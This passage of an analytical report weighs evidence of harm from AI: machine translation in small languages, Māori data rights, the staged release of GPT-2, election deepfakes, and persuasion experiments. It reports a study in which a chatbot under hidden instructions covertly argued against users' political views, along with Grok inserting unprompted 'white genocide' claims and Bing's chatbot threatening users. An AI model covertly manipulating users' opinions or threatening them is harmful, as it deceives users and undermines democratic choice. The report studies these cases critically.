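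Equal service is an odd baseline for harm, because the hospital could then remove the harm by making its Spanish translations worse. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection to equality. The demand for equal service makes more sense as a complaint about justice, which can be supported by the gap and the reasons for it, without showing that the tool left anyone worse off than before.

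### One article among thousands

Parfit also wrote the best-known discussion of harms to which each person contributes almost nothing. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to notice, but together the torturers leave the victims in agony. Parfit concludes that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

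Publishing one machine-translated article is rather like pressing the button once. A single page makes up about 0.0007 per cent of the Yiddish pages in mC4, and nobody could tell from a model's Yiddish whether the developers had left that page out. Parfit's argument still lets a critic blame the page's author, at least if the author could have known that many others were doing the same. A critic needs the argument less when the language is smaller. One article was about 0.07 per cent of the old Greenlandic Wikipedia, and a pupil who looked up Canada there would have read the mistake about its population.

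Shelly Kagan objected in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that there can't be cases like the torturers. If a victim goes from comfort to agony over a thousand presses, then at some point one more press must change what the victim would say about the pain. Nobody knows which press that will be, so each carries a small risk of being the one that matters. Suppose that, somewhere between the first and the thousandth bad article, a translation program gets bad enough to waste 5,000 hours of its users' time. If every article is equally likely to be the one that causes this, each has an expected loss of five hours, and a consequentialist can object to that without mentioning sets of acts.

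Whichever of them is right, a critic still has to show that the articles together do damage. Researchers haven't measured that part of the loop, and Parfit only explains how to divide the blame once a harm has been established.

The comparison with torturers also leaves out the developers. A company that trains a model can check its Yiddish pages and discard the bad ones all at once, as Katz and colleagues did by building a cleaner collection. If the loop turns out to damage a language, the company seems more to blame than a volunteer who pasted in one article to help.

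### Harm to a language community

In 2023 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, criticised OpenAI for training its speech recogniser, Whisper, on 1,381 hours of Māori audio from the web without asking Māori. Te Hiku makes this claim on behalf of a whole people, drawing on the idea that the language is a taonga, or treasure. The Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the state, accepted that idea in 1986. Te Hiku has gathered hundreds of hours of recorded speech in Māori and used them to build its own speech-recognition software. It won't sell the recordings, and licenses them only for uses that benefit Māori.

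Other communities make similar demands. In *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say* (Baker, 2026), Inuit developers say their language technology needs to stay in community hands. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study with teachers in Hawaiʻi, warns that without such control, companies can train AI on Indigenous material and give nothing back. *AdiBhashaa* (2025) presents a collection of translations into Indian tribal languages and a plan to govern the data jointly with the communities.

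Whisper may well have helped some Māori speakers, and probably left few worse off. Te Hiku's complaint would still hold, because it concerns who has the right to decide what happens to the language. In this report's terms, it alleges a wrong to a group. Evidence for it would show where the recordings came from, who agreed to their use, and on what terms. It is hardest to say whose agreement would have been enough. Te Hiku is well established in its community, but nobody elected it to speak for every Māori speaker, including any who would have welcomed Whisper. This would be less of a problem for Greenlanders, who elect their own parliament.

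Some philosophers deny that a group can suffer harm beyond the harm to its members. Michael Hartney argued in 1991 that communities matter only because they contribute to the lives of individuals. On this view, harm to Greenlandic is just harm to people, such as a grandmother whose grandchildren can't follow her stories. One reply, from Denise Réaume, is that some goods exist only when people enjoy them together, and a language is one of them, since nobody can have a conversation alone. But Hartney can agree and still say that each speaker bears a share of the loss.

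The two views differ when a language disappears and no individual is worse off. Suppose every family in a village freely switches from Greenlandic to Danish and prospers, and the grandchildren never miss the old language. A defender of groups will say that the community has lost something, while an individualist will see no harm. Few real disputes are like this, because speakers usually mind losing their language, so an investigator can mostly start with harm to individuals and leave open whether a community can be harmed when none of its members are.

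Surveys of individuals could still miss slow changes. A researcher would also want to know whether fewer children are learning the language, whether offices have stopped using it, and whether typical machine errors appear in the speech of people who never use the software. Google Translate added 110 languages in June 2024, including Greenlandic, so a researcher could compare them over several years with similar languages that weren't added. The comparison would be imperfect because languages with enough text for Google to add them may have been healthier to begin with.

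The decline of a language also has strong rival explanations. Global Voices' *Four villages in Tibet have a lot to tell us about AI* (2024) blames privilege and political exclusion for endangering languages, and argues that AI will change neither. In Greenland, public authorities often write legal documents in Danish, according to Eurac Research. If Greenlandic declined over the next decade, the Greenlandic Wikipedia would be one of the less likely causes, because people there largely ignored it.

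## Political persuasion by AI: when is a forecast enough to act on?

By the time anyone can prove that machine-written text has damaged a small language, it may be too late to repair it. People who worry about AI in politics make a similar case for acting on a forecast. But acting on a wrong forecast can also do harm. Companies and researchers have warned since 2019 that language models could fill politics with convincing lies, so there has been time to compare the warnings with what happened.

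### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several coherent paragraphs on a given subject, but withheld the full version and released a much smaller one. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse and spam. The company called the decision an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. The digital rights group EFF took no side on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but warned that hinting at dangers without backing them up also carried risks.

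OpenAI then released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the process, explains that the gaps between releases allowed time to study risks and benefits. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said the company planned to publish the full model within a few months unless, for example, somebody misused the version already out. OpenAI published the full model in November, and its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

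The absence of reported misuse is weak evidence that the original fear about GPT-2 was mistaken. A spammer who used GPT-2 would be unlikely to announce it, and OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat. The strongest version also wasn't public during the nine months before its release, so nobody could see what people would do with it. In a test by OpenAI's partners, readers rated the credibility of text from the full model at 6.91 on a ten-point scale, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to publish. Another partner showed that misuse was possible by training versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy, but this didn't show that anyone was misusing the model.

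OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model still seems reasonable, because the company could end the delay at any time but could not recall the model once others had copied it. Its warning also seems better founded now than in 2019. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with voters, although with far better models than GPT-2.

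### The elections of 2024

The best-known forecast came in January 2024, when the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the biggest risk of the next two years, based on a survey of more than 1,400 experts, policy-makers and business leaders. With almost three billion people due to vote, the World Economic Forum (2024) expected false information to present one of the biggest ever challenges to the democratic process. The report ranked concerns but gave no probability that AI would change an election and no estimate of how many votes it might shift, so it is hard to say what result would have proved the forecast wrong.

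In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in *WIRED* magazine's collection of political content made with AI for elections in 2024. Half of the uses weren't deceptive. For the rest, they estimated that similar content would have been cheap to make without AI.

Their comparison estimates marginal risk, the danger a technology adds to what people could already do without it. If a campaign can mislead voters with an old photograph and a false caption, a fake photograph made with AI adds little. But the estimate covers only content that journalists noticed, so it would miss private conversations between chatbots and voters. And even if a campaign can easily make one fake by hand, it doesn't follow that it could easily write 100,000 personal messages that way.

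People may also have held back in 2024 for reasons that won't last. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone instead of attacking a rival, to limit legal and reputational risks. If those risks held people back, the warnings may have been partly right about what the technology could do but wrong about what people would dare to do with it. Platforms had also made election safety commitments that year, which an election specialist quoted in The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) wants them to renew. When a forecast leads people to take precautions that work, it can look mistaken afterwards.

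The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* gives other reasons for thinking that people overestimated the effect of AI: mass persuasion is difficult, campaigns struggle to reach the voters they want, and tailoring messages with AI helps only a little. These are good reasons to expect a small effect, but nobody has measured how many votes AI moved in 2024. The researchers' longer paper, *Don't Panic Yet*, warns that alarm does harm, such as by leading to poor policy and lowering trust in democracy.

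A small effect on votes would have been very hard to detect. Suppose a researcher had surveyed 1,000 voters who saw political content made with AI and 1,000 otherwise identical voters who didn't. If the content had shifted votes by one percentage point, the survey would have detected the difference only about 7 per cent of the time. To detect it 80 per cent of the time, the researcher would have needed about 39,000 people in each group. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* says there is too little data to conclude that AI made no difference, which seems right given the sample sizes needed. It also says the worst predictions didn't come true, and that seems right too, because a collapse of public debate would have been visible without a survey.

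### AI against debaters and canvassers

Experiments can detect much smaller effects than election studies can, because researchers decide who is exposed to persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere report four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

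The human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, averaged eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | Additional shift caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
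| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it only tied with debaters who had spent eight more hours studying its methods. The restriction cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12.

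In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, talking to canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

None of these numbers measures harm. Someone who learns a true fact about a policy and changes their mind may be better off, and many donors will be glad they gave. The same shift in opinion could be harmful if a false claim caused it and led someone to vote against their own interests. The experiments contain some evidence for this worry. The number of claims a persuader made predicted the shift in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did, and the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt they had been lied to. But some models were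 more accurate on average than the human persuaders. A consequentialist would also ask what the AI replaced, since a voter who doesn't talk to a chatbot may be reading a misleading leaflet instead.

The participants had agreed to take part, but voters whom a campaign persuaded with a hidden AI could complain, like the users in the secret Reddit study, that they had not consented. Who controls the most persuasive AI systems is also a question of justice. If rival parties had equal access, their efforts might largely cancel out, but the company that builds the model could still decide which positions the model will argue for.

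The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned many of the participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be due to chance. The effect on donations was no longer detectable either. A conversation in the last week of a campaign could therefore matter much more than one several months earlier.

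### Eight weeks of covert argument

People in these experiments were paid to discuss politics. Outside a study, users may not bring up politics, and a chatbot that raises the subject itself risks annoying them. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment, and users noticed at once.

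Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested a subtler approach in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For 1,422 people, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, whenever there was a natural opening in a conversation. Another 1,106 used an ordinary version. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary version, but finished with one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

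The researchers then treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote. Eight weeks of covert argument had moved support by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. The 95 per cent interval for the covert effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the effect on this measure could be zero or large enough to decide many elections. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the effect was also very small and only just distinguishable from chance.

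Covert persuasion had so little effect partly because it rarely happened. After five weeks the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then gave everyone economic news and suggested topics, but 40 per cent of the covert group still never encountered the subject. Even for people who did encounter it, the chatbot's passing remarks had an estimated effect only about a fifth as large as that of a whole conversation openly arguing about basic income.

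The comparison between 1 and 21 points somewhat favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect as soon as it ended, when some of the covert arguments were already weeks old. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that such effects fade. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how much of the 21-point effect would have lasted.

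Forecasting the effect on an election means multiplying the effect of a conversation by the share of voters who have one. If one voter in 20 had an open conversation that moved opinion by 21 points, the average shift across all voters would be about 1 point. That could still matter. In an election with 10 million voters, a 1 per cent switch from one candidate to the other would change the margin by 200,000 votes. But Velez and colleagues chose basic income as their topic because few people hold firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election.

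People in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it, so a company that tried this might lose customers. A rights-based critic could object to the deception with no evidence beyond the hidden instruction.

### How much evidence should a government wait for?

Governments deciding whether to regulate AI often have only laboratory results and uncertain forecasts. Supporters of "evidence-based AI policy" want them to be cautious about regulating. In 2024 the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues wrote that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments make major policy commitments. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments shouldn't depart from existing regulation until they understand the marginal risks of AI.

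Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding strong evidence before acting can stop governments from getting it. Companies hold much of the evidence and have little reason to publish what makes them look bad. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. And a clean record can mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed during its tenth launch.

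Casper and colleagues draw their main historical evidence from tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic measures. They describe a pattern in which an industry funds doubtful science, points to the resulting disagreement, and asks for more research.

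These examples are less useful for judging forecasts than they seem. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco industry was resisting evidence that existed. That is a good reason to distrust an interested party's claim that the evidence is too weak, but it doesn't show that governments should act when the evidence really is weak. The warnings in these examples also all proved right. A fair test would include warnings that proved wrong, and the predictions about 2024 might be among them.

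In their best argument, Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks and report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, which usually cost less and produce information.

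On this point the two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and a slightly larger group have since acknowledged that tobacco companies used inconclusive studies to delay regulation. They now argue that policy should help produce evidence as well as follow it, by encouraging tests before release, protecting outside researchers and tracking harms afterwards. Casper and colleagues also complain that the 2024 article didn't list the company ties of five of its authors. Those ties are a reason to check the article's arguments more carefully, but they don't make the arguments wrong.

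People also disagree about what counts as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts simulations, adversarial tests and historical experience, as well as harms that have already happened. By that definition, the persuasion experiments are evidence about elections even if AI has not yet affected one. By a stricter definition, they show only how AI affected the people who took part.

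Marginal risk is a useful idea in this dispute, but it can't serve as a test that regulators must always apply first. Any estimate of it depends on the baseline. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, the AI added 5.9 points of persuasion compared with canvassers and nearly 13 compared with no political conversation. The first figure is relevant if a campaign replaces canvassers with AI, and the second if it uses AI to reach voters whom no canvasser would have visited. Nobody can know which will be more common until campaigns have used the technology for a while.

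Companies often call for decisions based on evidence. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, compared the sources cited in 2,664 comments that companies, universities, campaigners and others sent to American federal agencies in 40 consultations on AI. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did.

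Tran and colleagues conclude that businesses aren't using public comments alone to overwhelm regulators with technical information. They also think the low citation counts conflict with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy. The second conclusion is weaker because the study counted sources without assessing whether they supported the claims. A company may cite nothing when it describes its own test results, and a university can cite 30 papers that are barely relevant. Companies can also lobby officials directly or leave the citations to their trade associations.

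### Better safe than sorry?

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to say when governments should act without proof. Governments adopted a weak version in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, which states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Hardly anyone objects to weak versions like this one, but they don't specify how much evidence is enough or how much a government should spend.

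Strong versions of the precautionary principle require action. Under the Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners wrote in 1998, people should take precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if the causal link isn't fully established. The statement also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Applied to AI, this would require a company to prove, before releasing a chatbot, that it won't distort elections.

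The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle forbids both action and inaction. Releasing a chatbot might mislead voters, but withholding it might leave them less well informed, so the principle forbids both. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. For example, a vivid story about a deepfake is easier to remember than the case of a voter who never found out what a party stood for.

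The philosopher Daniel Steel answers Sunstein's charge of paralysis in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argues that a government has to apply the same version of the principle to the precaution as to the danger. The government first decides how serious a possible harm must be, and how strong the evidence for it must be, to justify a precaution. If a precaution might itself cause a harm that meets this standard, the principle doesn't recommend it. Of the remaining precautions, the government should prefer the less costly ones. A ban on secretly instructing chatbots to change users' politics would probably pass, because it is hard to think of a serious harm it might cause. A ban on discussing politics with chatbots might not pass if it left many voters less informed. Someone still has to set the standard of evidence, though, and people who disagree about AI will probably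 disagree about that too.

Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) avoids the paralysis by limiting the cases to which the principle applies. It borrows John Rawls's conditions for using the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule makes sense when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and could face an unacceptable outcome. Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic, so nobody has to guard against every imaginable disaster. These conditions will rarely all hold for both releasing a technology and withholding it. Political chatbots probably don't meet them at present, because many people care a good deal about what they gain from using the chatbots. Where the conditions fail, a government still has to compare the possible harms and benefits of each option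 and how likely they are.

### The price of waiting for proof

Suppose buying a safeguard now costs £2 million and would prevent a loss of £100 million that has a 5 per cent chance of happening. Never buying it costs £5 million on average, so it is better to act on the forecast than to ignore it, even though the forecast is 95 per cent likely to be a false alarm.

A government could also wait and buy the safeguard only if the danger proves real. In the 95 per cent of cases where it isn't, waiting costs nothing. In the other 5 per cent, the government pays 2 for the safeguard and also suffers whatever part of the loss occurs before the proof arrives. If 40 per cent of the loss comes first, the average cost of waiting is

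0.05 × (40 + 2) = 2.1

and if only 20 per cent comes first, it is

0.05 × (20 + 2) = 1.1

If the danger would do equal damage to each of the next five elections and researchers can prove it after one, waiting has an expected loss of 1.1 and is clearly better than acting now. If they need two elections, the expected loss from waiting rises to 2.1, and acting now is slightly better. The two options are equal when 38 per cent of the damage comes before the proof. If the forecast gave the danger a 4 per cent chance instead of 5, waiting through two elections would have an expected loss of 1.68 and would be better than acting now.

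The calculation assumes that proof always arrives if the danger is real. The studies of 2024 show how unsafe that assumption is. If researchers have only an even chance of detecting the damage after the first election, and otherwise never detect it, the average cost of waiting rises from 1.1 to

0.05 × (0.5 × 22 + 0.5 × 100) = 3.05

which is worse than acting now. Waiting for evidence is a good policy only if someone is collecting evidence that could reveal the harm.

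Irreversible harms strengthen the case for acting early when most of the loss happens at once. If a party won one election through mass deception and then abolished fair elections, proof would come too late, and the loss from waiting would be 5, the same as from never acting. But precautions can be irreversible too. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when people expect to learn more, they have a reason to avoid choices they can't undo. Their result supports OpenAI's delay in 2019, since OpenAI could still publish GPT-2 later but couldn't reverse its publication. It would also count against a law that permanently closed a useful service.

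Waiting for proof of a slow harm does little damage if researchers can spot the harm early, but otherwise most of the loss may come before the proof. Lung cancer usually develops decades after a person starts smoking, so by the time the deaths revealed the danger, millions of other smokers had already damaged their lungs. A gradual loss of trust in elections could be similar, since each year's change might be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

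Governments can shorten the wait for proof. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could regularly send chatbots the same questions and look for sudden changes in the answers. Suppose such audits cost 0.5 and bring proof after one election instead of two. The average cost of waiting then falls from 2.1 to 1.1. Adding the audits brings it to 1.6, which is less than the 2 it would cost to buy the safeguard now.
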